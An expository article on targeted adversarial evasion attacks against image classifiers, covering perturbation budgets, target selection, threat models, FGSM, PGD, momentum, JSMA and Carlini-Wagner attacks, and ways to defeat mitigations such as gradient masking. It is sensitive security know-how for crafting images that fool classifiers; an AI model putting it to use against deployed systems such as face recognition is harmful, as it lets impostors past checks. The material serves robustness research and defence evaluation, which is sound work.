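# Targeted Evasion Attacks on Image Classifiers and Low-Cost Mitigations

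## Evasion, target classes and how success is measured

A targeted evasion attack is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes a trained image classifier assign it to a wrong class chosen by the attacker. The change is usually so faint that a person still recognizes the original object. Researchers have proposed many low-cost countermeasures, such as recompressing each image before classification or training the classifier on softened labels. Their effectiveness is hard to establish because a countermeasure can prevent the classifier from choosing the attacker's class without making it choose the correct one, and because an attacker who knows about the countermeasure can design the image to get around it.

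Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed the effect on AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection. They randomly selected photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and added a faint, separately computed pattern of pixel changes to each. AlexNet classified every altered photograph shown in the paper as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. If that figure uses the root-mean-square measure the paper defines for its handwritten-digit experiments, a typical pixel changed by fewer than two of the 255 brightness steps.

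They defined the task as finding the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes the classifier output a target label $l$ on $x + r$, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. This definition still largely holds. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. In an untargeted comparison on the digits, where any wrong class counted as an error, computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong still left half of the digits correctly classified.

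### From pixels to a class

A classifier is a function that takes an image, as a list of numbers, and returns one class from a fixed list. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a notation that serves here too. The network first computes one score per class, the logit $z_i$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

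$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

As an example, a network with only three classes receives a photograph of a cat and computes logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ostrich. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 87.6, 11.8 and 0.6 per cent. The margin of ostrich over cat is the ostrich logit minus the cat logit, which is −5. This margin also equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the margin nor the probabilities. An attacker who wants the output "ostrich" has to raise the ostrich logit above both of the others. If the altered image has logits of 2 for cat, 3 for ostrich and 4 for dog, the attack fails because the network outputs "dog", even though the ostrich logit is now higher than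 the cat logit.

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how badly the probabilities fit a given label. For a single label it is $-\log p_i$, here 0.13 for cat and 5.13 for ostrich. Training lowers the cross-entropy of the correct labels by adjusting the network's weights. A targeted attacker adjusts the image instead of the weights, to lower the cross-entropy of the target class or some related quantity.

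### What a budget of 8/255 allows

The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the change to the image, and it has no meaning until one names the norm, the rule for measuring the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image:

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i - x'_i|$$

The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$. Some attacks use a third measure, L0, which counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much.

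Image files commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value in the image at once, each by up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values cannot go below 0. This budget is large compared with what the strongest attacks need. Carlini and Wagner, whose paper deals only with targeted attacks, made the ImageNet network Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of one step.

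Budgets in different norms do not convert at a fixed rate. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 length of about 1.7. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same change gives about 12.2. *Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, gives this dependence on image size as a reason why computer-vision work often prefers L-infinity. An L2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change. On the 32-by-32 image, a budget of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3/255 in every number, or of half the brightness range in a single one. Neither norm tracks human perception closely, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best.

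Experiments use the budget in two ways, which Li and colleagues call constrained and least-cost attacks. A constrained attack fixes ε and pushes the image as far towards the target as the budget permits, so the result is a success rate at that ε. A least-cost attack finds the smallest change that succeeds, so the result is a distance. A least-cost attack can still have a success rate of 100 per cent after a mitigation has doubled the distance, so the mitigation's effect has to be judged by the distance.

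### Evasion, poisoning and two meanings of "targeted"

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training by inserting or altering training data or by tampering with the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and deployed, and the adversary changes only the input. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the adversary plants a trigger pattern during training and later adds it to the images that the model should get wrong. Because evasion leaves the model unchanged, a defender can hope to counter it by processing the input image or the model's output scores.

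An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the class the attacker chose beforehand. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that let the wearer either escape face recognition, which is an untargeted attack, or pass for another person, which is a targeted one. Only the targeted attack lets the wearer through a door that is restricted to that person.

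Older security literature uses "targeted" differently. In a scheme by Barreno and colleagues, summarised by Li and colleagues, a "targeted" attack is one where the attacker cares about one particular input or a small set of inputs, and the opposite is "indiscriminate". A spammer who needs one specific message to get past a filter mounts a targeted attack in that sense. Li and colleagues attribute the change in meaning to the number of classes. Intrusion detection and similar tasks mostly have two outcomes, so the wrong answer the attacker wants is obvious, whereas an image classifier may have thousands of classes, so choosing a particular wrong class becomes a separate goal. The NIST glossary still uses the older sense in "targeted poisoning attack", which it defines as one that changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples. From here on, "targeted" always refers to the output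 class.

### How the attacker picks the class

A real attacker has a reason for wanting a particular class, but an experimenter has to choose the target by some rule, and that rule can decide the result. The most neutral rule is to draw the target at random from all the wrong classes, which Carlini and Wagner call the average case. Another option is a fixed rule, such as taking the next label in the list. Carlini and Wagner do this in their illustrations, where the target for every image of class $l$ is class $l+1$, and the last of the ten classes wraps round to the first.

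Other rules choose the target from the classifier's own scores. One picks the runner-up, the wrong class with the highest logit on the unaltered image. This class often resembles the true one, so a tabby cat might become another breed of cat. Another rule picks the least likely class, which might turn the tabby into a container ship. Li and colleagues describe this choice in connection with an iterative attack by Kurakin and colleagues. These rules need only one attack per image, but a class's score is an imperfect guide to how much the image must change.

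Carlini and Wagner also ran the attack with every wrong class as the target, and reported the easiest target as the best case and the hardest as the worst case. This takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so there they sampled 100 random targets and reported the easiest and hardest of those. The best case is in effect an untargeted attack, which they describe as a quicker and often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest result.

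If an attacker can make a classifier assign an image to six of the nine possible wrong classes within the budget, the attack's success rate is 100 per cent for the best-case target, 0 per cent for the worst-case target and 67 per cent on average for a random target. A success rate for a targeted attack is therefore incomplete without an account of how the experimenters chose the targets.

### What the attacker knows

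In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can calculate exactly how each logit responds to each pixel. In black-box settings, the attacker can at most send images to the model and observe its outputs. If these include probabilities or logits, the attacker can estimate the useful direction by making small changes to the image and observing how the scores change. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks score-based. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label, which reveals only which side of a boundary the image is on. An attacker who cannot or does not want to query the model builds the image on a surrogate, a different model that is open to inspection, and relies on transfer, the tendency of such images to work on other models as well. Gray-box settings fall between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows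 the architecture but not the weights.

White-box access is a strong assumption. Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test systems against worst-case adversaries, but it does not describe everyday fraud. They cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless consider the white-box assumption realistic as well as conservative, because an attacker with query access can train a substitute for the hidden model and attack that.

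An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their knowledge of the mitigation. An attacker may have every weight of the classifier but not know that the operator compresses each image before classifying it. Another may know about the compression from the product's documentation without ever having seen the weights.

### Three outcomes after a mitigation

Once a mitigation is in place, the classifier can assign an attacked image to the target class, its true class, or another wrong class. Target success rate is the share of attacked images assigned to the target class, and recovery rate is the share assigned to their true class. Neither rate determines the other, because the share assigned to other wrong classes can vary.

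This example uses 100 hypothetical images, all of which the bare classifier labels correctly before the attack. The attacker picks a target class for each image and alters the image. The table shows the results for the bare classifier and for two hypothetical mitigations.

| | Target class | True class | Another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Mitigation A | 10 | 22 | 68 |
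| Mitigation B | 10 | 84 | 6 |

Both mitigations cut target success from 95 to 10. The classifier labels most images correctly again under B, but under A it still mislabels 78 images, and the attacker has only lost control over which wrong label it gives. This is plausible because the target class may lead by a margin so narrow that a slight disturbance removes it, while the attack has already pushed the true class well down the ranking.

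For an untargeted attack the distinction between A and B could not stay hidden. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define attack success as the share of initially correct images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Accuracy under attack then follows from clean accuracy by simple multiplication:

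$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

With mitigation A, the untargeted attack success rate is 78 per cent. Since clean accuracy on these images is 100 per cent, accuracy under attack is 22 per cent. Using the target success rate of 10 per cent in the same formula would give an accuracy of 90 per cent, which is 68 points too high because it counts images classified into other wrong classes as correct.

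Which figure matters most depends on what the classifier is for. If face recognition controls a door, an impostor whom the system takes for a stranger stays outside, so a fall in target success is useful even if recovery is poor. Recovery matters more in a car, where reading a stop sign as a no-parking sign is little better than reading it as a speed limit. Target success can also be misleading on its own. A classifier that ignored the image and picked one of 1,000 classes at random would hold target success to 0.1 per cent, but its recovery rate and clean accuracy would be equally low. A defender therefore also needs to measure clean accuracy with the mitigation switched on, because the mitigation acts on every image, not only the attacked ones.

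The measured success rate also depends on which images are counted. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave out images that the classifier already got wrong. Without that rule, ordinary mistakes can be counted as successful attacks. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80 per cent of the time, the best-case attack needs no change to the image in the other 20 per cent of cases.

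### Unaware attacks, adaptive attacks and gradient masking

In an unaware attack, the attacker optimises the image against the classifier alone, and the defender then adds a mitigation, such as a compression step, in front of the classifier. This test is relevant to attackers who work from a public copy of a model and never learn what the operator has added. It is also the easiest test for a mitigation to pass, because the image may sit just inside the target class, where almost any change can move it out.

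An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a known mitigation, for example by including the compression step in the optimisation. Success rates can differ greatly between adaptive attacks and attacks that ignore the mitigation. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of a first network, had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Carlini and Wagner's stronger targeted attacks then succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a later study in which Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences with attacks designed for the purpose. Although a successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, a defence may withstand an attack only because the attack was poor.

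Gradient masking is a common cause of such misleading failures. Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, the list of slopes that indicates how the loss changes with each pixel. Under gradient masking, these slopes vanish or point the wrong way, although adversarial images still exist within the budget. For example, if a preprocessing step rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny adjustment to a pixel usually does not change the rounded value, so the calculated slope is zero and the attack makes no progress. A larger adjustment would cross to the next level and could still fool the classifier. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and expectation over transformation (EOT) handles random steps by optimising the average loss over many draws. An attacker can also avoid using the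 defended model's gradients, as Carlini and Wagner did when they built high-confidence adversarial images on an undefended network and found that they transferred to the distilled one.

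## Building a targeted example with full access to the model

A white-box attacker computes gradients with respect to the input image by backpropagation, the same procedure that computes them for the weights in training. The attacks below all use these gradients to change an image so that the model assigns it to a target class $t$. They differ mainly in the quantity they minimise and in how they keep the change small.

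### The 2013 formulation

The condition "the classifier outputs $t$" is hard to optimise directly, because the output label jumps from one class to another and has no slope in between. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner, their attack solves

$$\min_{r}\; c\,\|r\|_2^2 + \mathrm{loss}_t(x+r) \quad \text{subject to } x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

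where $\mathrm{loss}_t$ is usually the cross-entropy of the target label, $-\log p_t$. The constant $c$ sets the price of distance. If $c$ is very large, the best solution is to leave the image almost unchanged and miss the target. If $c$ is very small, the attack reaches the target with a needlessly large change. The attacker solves the problem again and again with different values of $c$ and keeps the shortest change that still produces the target class.

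Each of these runs uses a version of L-BFGS that accepts upper and lower bounds on the pixels. L-BFGS is an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients. The solution is only approximate because the exact problem is hard to solve for a deep network, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow and colleagues, describes the method as reliable but too computationally demanding to run inside a training loop.

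### An example with three classes

Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that linear classifiers are vulnerable to these attacks, so a very small one can show what a targeted attack has to do. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and each logit is twice the value of one pixel. The logits for classes A, B and C are then 1.2, 1.0 and 0.4, and the classifier outputs A.

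Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the attacker can lower the A pixel by ε and raise the B pixel by ε. Each change raises the margin of B over A by 2ε, for a total of 4ε. The margin starts at −0.2, so the classifier outputs B once ε is just over 0.05. The margin of C over A starts at −0.8, so targeting C requires a budget of just over 0.2.

With ε at 0.21, an attacker who wants C might therefore lower A, raise C and leave B alone. This fails:

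| Change to the image | Pixels (A, B, C) | Logits (A, B, C) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 | 1.20, 1.00, 0.40 | A |
| A down and C up by 0.21 | 0.39, 0.50, 0.41 | 0.78, 1.00, 0.82 | B |
| A and B down, C up by 0.21 | 0.39, 0.29, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.58, 0.82 | C |

In the second row, C now scores higher than the original class, but B, which the attacker ignored, scores highest. With 1,000 classes, the target class must score higher than all 999 others.

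The best change also depends on the norm. The shortest change in L2 lowers A by 0.167 and B by 0.067 and raises C by 0.233, for a length of 0.294. This brings all three pixels to about 0.433, where the classes tie, and a slightly larger change in the same direction makes C the top class. An attacker who wants to alter as few pixels as possible can raise only the C pixel, from 0.2 to just above 0.6.

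### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method as a cheap alternative to L-BFGS. It computes one gradient and takes one step. The original version is untargeted and increases the loss of the true class. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the targeted version, which decreases the loss of the target class:

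$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_t(x)\big), \qquad L_t = -\log p_t$$

The update uses the sign of the gradient because the L-infinity budget limits each pixel's change separately. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, each pixel would contribute independently, and the attacker would gain most by moving each one the full distance ε in whichever direction lowers the loss. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares the targeted update to training on the image with the attacker's false label, and the untargeted update to undoing the training.

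To see which way the step goes, one first needs the gradient of the loss in the logits. Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy gives

$$L_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. The first term contributes −1 for the target logit and nothing for the others. Hence

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=t], \qquad \nabla_z L_t = p - e_t$$

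where $e_t$ is the one-hot target, a list with 1 in the target's position and 0 everywhere else. The chain rule carries this back to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L_t = \sum_i \big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=t]\big)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

A step against this gradient raises the target logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to its class's current probability, so the logits of unlikely classes barely change.

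In the three-class example, softmax turns the logits into probabilities of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. With C as the target, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.44, 0.36, −0.80). Each pixel affects only its own logit, so the pixel gradient has the same signs, and the step lowers A and B and raises C. This produces the third row of the table, and the attacker doesn't have to work out which other classes matter.

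One step is enough here because the classifier is linear, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues used the one-step attack, with the least likely class as the target, on an Inception v3 network that had 78.4 per cent clean accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 27.2 per cent at a budget of 8/255 but only to 29.5 per cent at 16/255, probably because the larger step went beyond the region where the original gradient was a good guide. These figures count any wrong class as an error, so they do not measure how often the network chose the target.

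### A gradient that fades as the attack succeeds

The absolute values of the entries in $p - e_t$ add up to $2(1-p_t)$. At the start of an attack, $p_t$ is close to zero, so the total is close to its maximum of 2. Greater confidence in the true class leaves less probability for the target and brings the total closer to 2. As the image moves into the target class, $p_t$ approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks toward zero.

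The untargeted attack increases $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Its gradient is $p - e_y$, with a total size of $2(1-p_y)$. Unlike the targeted attack's gradient, it is smallest when the model is confident and correct, and it grows as the attack succeeds.

The model gave the cat photograph from the previous section probabilities of 87.6 per cent for cat, 11.8 for dog and 0.6 for ostrich. The total gradient starts at 1.99 for a targeted attack towards ostrich and at 0.25 for an untargeted attack. Once the ostrich probability reaches 99 per cent, the targeted gradient has fallen to 0.02, while the untargeted one is at least 1.98.

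A sign step ignores these gradient sizes, so a slope of 0.001 moves a pixel as far as a slope of 1. The sizes matter when an attack weighs the loss against distance, as L-BFGS does, or adds up gradients over many steps. They also matter when an attacker wants the target class to win by a wide margin, because the cross-entropy gradient becomes small once the target has most of the probability.

### Repeating the step

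The obvious remedy for a curved loss is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues write the targeted version as

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_t(x_k)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

where α is the step size and the clipping returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget. They used steps of 1/255 and ten iterations for a budget of 8/255. A pixel that starts at 120 can thus reach 112 after eight steps and stay there, or turn back if its slope changes sign halfway. The one-step attack has to commit to 112 or 128 at once.

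This attack first appeared in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), with the least likely class as its target. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often led to uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. In their tests on an ordinary Inception v3 network, the iterated attack reduced accuracy to 1.8 per cent at 8/255 and to 0.7 per cent at 16/255, where the single step had left more than a quarter of the images correctly classified. The drop in accuracy again includes images misclassified as any wrong class, not only the target.

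The general form of this procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), in which the attacker projects the image back to the nearest point within the budget after each step. For L-infinity, this projection is the clipping just described. For L2, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it exceeds ε. Implementations often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the attack from several such points, because gradient descent can get stuck.

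Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, let each step draw on earlier gradients as well as the current one. The targeted version is

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\,g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L_t(x_k)}{\|\nabla_x L_t(x_k)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

where μ controls how much of the past the attack retains. If μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled slopes over three steps are 3, 3 and −1, plain PGD reverses the pixel at the third step. With momentum the running total is still 5, and the pixel keeps going. If μ is 0, the method reduces to the ordinary iterated attack. Dong and colleagues set α to ε divided by the number of steps, so the image cannot leave the budget.

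The momentum method divides each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, because the gradient's scale varies between steps, especially in a targeted attack. Without the division, the large early gradients would outweigh the small later ones. Momentum mainly helps examples transfer to other models and makes little difference to an attacker who has the weights. In untargeted tests on Inception v3, the iterated attack succeeded on every image both with and without momentum.

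### Changing only a few pixels

Papernot and colleagues took a different approach in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). Their attack, usually known as JSMA (Jacobian-based saliency map attack), changes a small number of pixels by a large amount. It starts by computing the derivative of every output $F_j$ with respect to every pixel $x_i$. It then gives each pixel a score for how much raising it would help the target:

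$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel scores highly if raising it increases the target class's output and decreases the combined output of all other classes. A mirrored formula finds pixels to lower. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels by a set amount, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the classifier outputs the target class or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

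If the outputs are softmax probabilities, the score is the square of the target's slope, because probabilities add up to 1 and any gain for the target is an equal loss for the other classes combined. The two conditions are separate requirements only when the attack uses logits, as it does in one of the two versions that Carlini and Wagner tested. Few single pixels may then meet both conditions, so the practical algorithm scores pairs of pixels by their combined effect. A pair can qualify even if one of its pixels would fail alone.

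Adding up the other classes' logits has a drawback, because the model predicts the target whenever the target's logit is higher than the largest of the others. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack rejects this pixel even though the least likely class was never close to being predicted.

The search over pairs also requires a lot of computation. A handwritten MNIST digit has 784 pixels and about 307,000 pairs, which is manageable. A 299-by-299 colour image has 268,203 values, and Carlini and Wagner put the work at $2^{36}$ operations per step. They found that the attack's success dropped sharply without the pair search.

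### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the 2013 formulation and reconsidered each part of it. Their L2 attack solves

$$\min_{w}\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w)+1\big)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $c$ multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so increasing $c$ makes the attack more likely to succeed but also makes the change to the image larger. Increasing $c$ in the L-BFGS formula has the opposite effect.

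The tanh substitution keeps the pixels valid. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, $x'$ lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and the attacker can use any optimiser without worrying about bounds. Simpler solutions have side effects. Clipping the image after every step interferes with optimisers that use information from earlier steps. If the clipping is part of the loss function, the loss has zero slope with respect to a pixel that has gone far beyond 1, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring the pixel back. Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable.

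The function $f$ is the margin loss, defined as the largest logit among the non-target classes minus the target's logit. It reaches zero when the two are equal. Its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 for the non-target class with the largest logit, −1 for the target and 0 for every other class. Unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, this gradient keeps the same magnitude until the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit by κ, then becomes zero.

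The confidence parameter κ sets how far into the target class the attack moves the image. With κ at 0, the classification loss stops driving the change once the target's logit equals the highest other logit, and the distance term keeps the image at the decision boundary. With κ at 5, the attack continues until the target's logit is 5 above every other, which makes the target's probability at least 148 times that of any other class. This requires a larger change to the image, but the result tolerates more disturbance afterwards.

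Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and with $c$ above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more. In their comparison of loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each. In 70 per cent of cases, the smallest working $c$ gave a distance within 5 per cent of the best they could find, and in 98 per cent of cases it was within 30 per cent. The attack can also restart from several random points near the original image, in case the optimiser first ends in a poor local solution.

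Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after comparing seven loss functions on 1,000 MNIST attacks. With random targets and the tanh substitution, both the margin loss and cross-entropy reached the target every time, but cross-entropy needed changes about a quarter larger (an L2 norm of 4.35 against 3.47). Losses that used the probabilities without taking a logarithm succeeded in only 44 to 55 per cent of cases. They nevertheless describe cross-entropy as the worst performer, which does not match their success rates.

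Their explanation also fits some of these losses better than others. They argue that the gradient is tiny near the original image and then grows rapidly, so no single $c$ can balance loss against distance throughout the optimization. This is true of a loss that uses the target probability directly, because its slope in the target logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is almost zero when $p_t$ is. The logarithm in cross-entropy divides the slope by $p_t$, which cancels the small factor, so the gradient in the logits starts large and fades, as derived above. A fixed $c$ is a poor compromise for cross-entropy too, but because the gradient shrinks rather than grows.

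The L0 and L-infinity norms needed different algorithms. L0 has no useful gradient, so the attack first solves the L2 problem with every pixel available. It then finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, permanently restores its original value and solves the problem again, repeating this until it can't find a solution. JSMA instead starts with an empty set of pixels and adds to it. In L-infinity, a direct penalty applies only to the largest change, so the optimiser reduces the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10 per cent each time all the changes are below it.

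Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image and produced images that their network classified as each of the ten digits. A person could not recognize any of the digits, so these attacks do not work by drawing the target.

### When rivals take turns

The margin loss targets only the strongest competing class at each step, so a single large step can fail. In the three-class example, the target is C and the strongest competitor at the start is A, so the gradient with respect to the logits is (1, 0, −1). A single sign step of 0.21 lowers A and raises C but leaves B unchanged, which is the failed attempt in the second row of the table. Smaller steps solve the problem here. Once A falls below B, the loss switches to B, and the attack alternates between lowering A and B until C leads.

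In a deep network, lowering the score of one class that competes with the target can raise the score of another. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, tracked this effect in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In one attack on a CIFAR-10 image, the top prediction alternated between two wrong classes for 40 iterations and never reached the target. Against one adversarially trained network, the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times for 226 of 512 images, at one or more of the budgets they tried.

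Lin and colleagues replaced the margin loss with one that pushes down every class above the target at the same time:

$$L_{\mathrm{MD}} = \sum_i \max(0,\; z_i + \delta - z_t)$$

where δ is a tiny constant that breaks ties. In the example, A and B are both above C, so the gradient is (1, 1, −2), and a single step again moves A down, B down and C up. Auto-PGD found 0.5 to 12.3 per cent more adversarial examples on average with this loss than with earlier ones, depending on the dataset and model. Cross-entropy also pushes down all rivals at once, yet the margin loss had beaten it against most of the networks in these tests. Considering every rival is therefore not sufficient for a strong attack. Cross-entropy still spends part of its effort on classes that are already below the target.

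They also changed how the attack stays within its budget. PGD computes a gradient as if there were no limit and then clips the excess, so much of a step may be wasted on pixels that cannot change any further. Their attack lets the image exceed the budget for a while and adds the squared excess to the loss, with a weight that increases if the image goes too far over. It found another 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of adversarial examples and took 11 to 19 per cent less time. The tests used adversarially trained networks, on which a better attack can show an advantage.

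### Success rates on standard models

Ordinary networks leave much less room. Carlini and Wagner measured how often each attack reached a random target when there was no limit on the size of the change:

| Attack (target success rate, %) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 42 | 51 | 2 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| JSMA | 100 | 100 | 0 (too costly to run) |
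| Carlini and Wagner, each norm | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These results from 2016 are old, but they established that a single step is a poor targeted attack, even when the attacker can try every value of ε. With the hardest of the nine possible targets, it succeeded on none of the MNIST images and on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. A few more gradient computations were enough to bring success close to 100 per cent, and no attack took more than a few minutes per image. The next section covers how far the image had to move for different targets.

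Newer networks have not changed the picture much. Labib, Mondal and Manab (2023), in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation*, adapted DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear and steps straight to the nearest class boundary. Their version steps to the boundary between the original class and the target:

$$r = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad w = \nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$$

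It repeats the step until the network outputs the target with at least 95 per cent confidence. On ImageNet photographs with random targets, it succeeded on 97 per cent of images for ResNet-50, Inception v3 and two other convolutional networks, and on 89 per cent for a Vision Transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attack had no fixed budget but stopped after 100 iterations. The formula ignores third classes, and the Vision Transformer needed more than twice as many iterations as ResNet-50. Its lower success rate may therefore be due as much to the attack's limits as to the network's robustness.

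*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent benchmark figures. They attacked ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and 300 iterations, using 1,000 images with preassigned targets. Many of the targeted attacks reached the target on 97 to 100 per cent of images on ResNet-50 itself. The paper prints the success formula for untargeted attacks, but its tables evidently count hits on the target, because most of these targeted attacks score close to zero against an adversarially trained network, where untargeted attacks score around 40 per cent or more.

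These attacks are meant to transfer to other models, and some did much worse on ResNet-50. An attack that only maximises the target's logit reached 57.2 per cent. In the three-class example, such an attack would raise the C pixel to 0.41 and leave A at 0.6, so the output would not change. This may partly explain the low rate, although a deep network's logits share most of their computation and rarely change independently. The logit loss is of interest mainly for transfer.

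A white-box attacker with a good iterative method can nearly always make an ordinary network output the chosen class. Defenders should therefore judge a mitigation against a baseline attack success rate of 97 to 100 per cent. A much lower rate on an undefended network suggests a weak attack or a very tight budget.

### Saving the result as an image file

The optimisation treats pixels as continuous numbers, but saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 1/255, shifting it by up to half a step. If the original image came from such a file, any change smaller than half a step disappears.

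Rounding to whole pixel values hardly matters for a large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner report that it rarely affects the one-step attack at a budget of 0.1, or about 25 pixel-value steps. Rounding doesn't change the result of Kurakin and colleagues' iterated attack, because the attack starts from whole-number values and moves them by whole steps. JSMA, as Carlini and Wagner describe it, sets the chosen pixels to fully black or fully white, which are already valid values.

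Attacks with the smallest perturbations are the most vulnerable to rounding. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on ImageNet needed a perturbation with an average length of 0.96 for a random target. Spread evenly over 268,203 values, this would change each by about 0.47 steps, and rounding would remove the whole perturbation. The real perturbation is uneven, so part of it survives, but an image exactly on the class boundary can easily fall out of the target class. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the image and, if it no longer works, search nearby whole-number values by changing one pixel at a time. This repair never failed, and their success rates are for the rounded images. A positive κ also helps because it gives the target class a lead that rounding has to overcome.

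Lin and colleagues noticed that PGD could produce images that reached the target class but no longer did so after rounding. At each iteration, they made a rounded copy, clipped it to the budget and classified it. If the copy reached the target, the attack stopped and counted as a success. Otherwise, it continued from the unrounded version. They also chose budgets that were multiples of 1/255, so that the edge of the budget was a valid pixel value.

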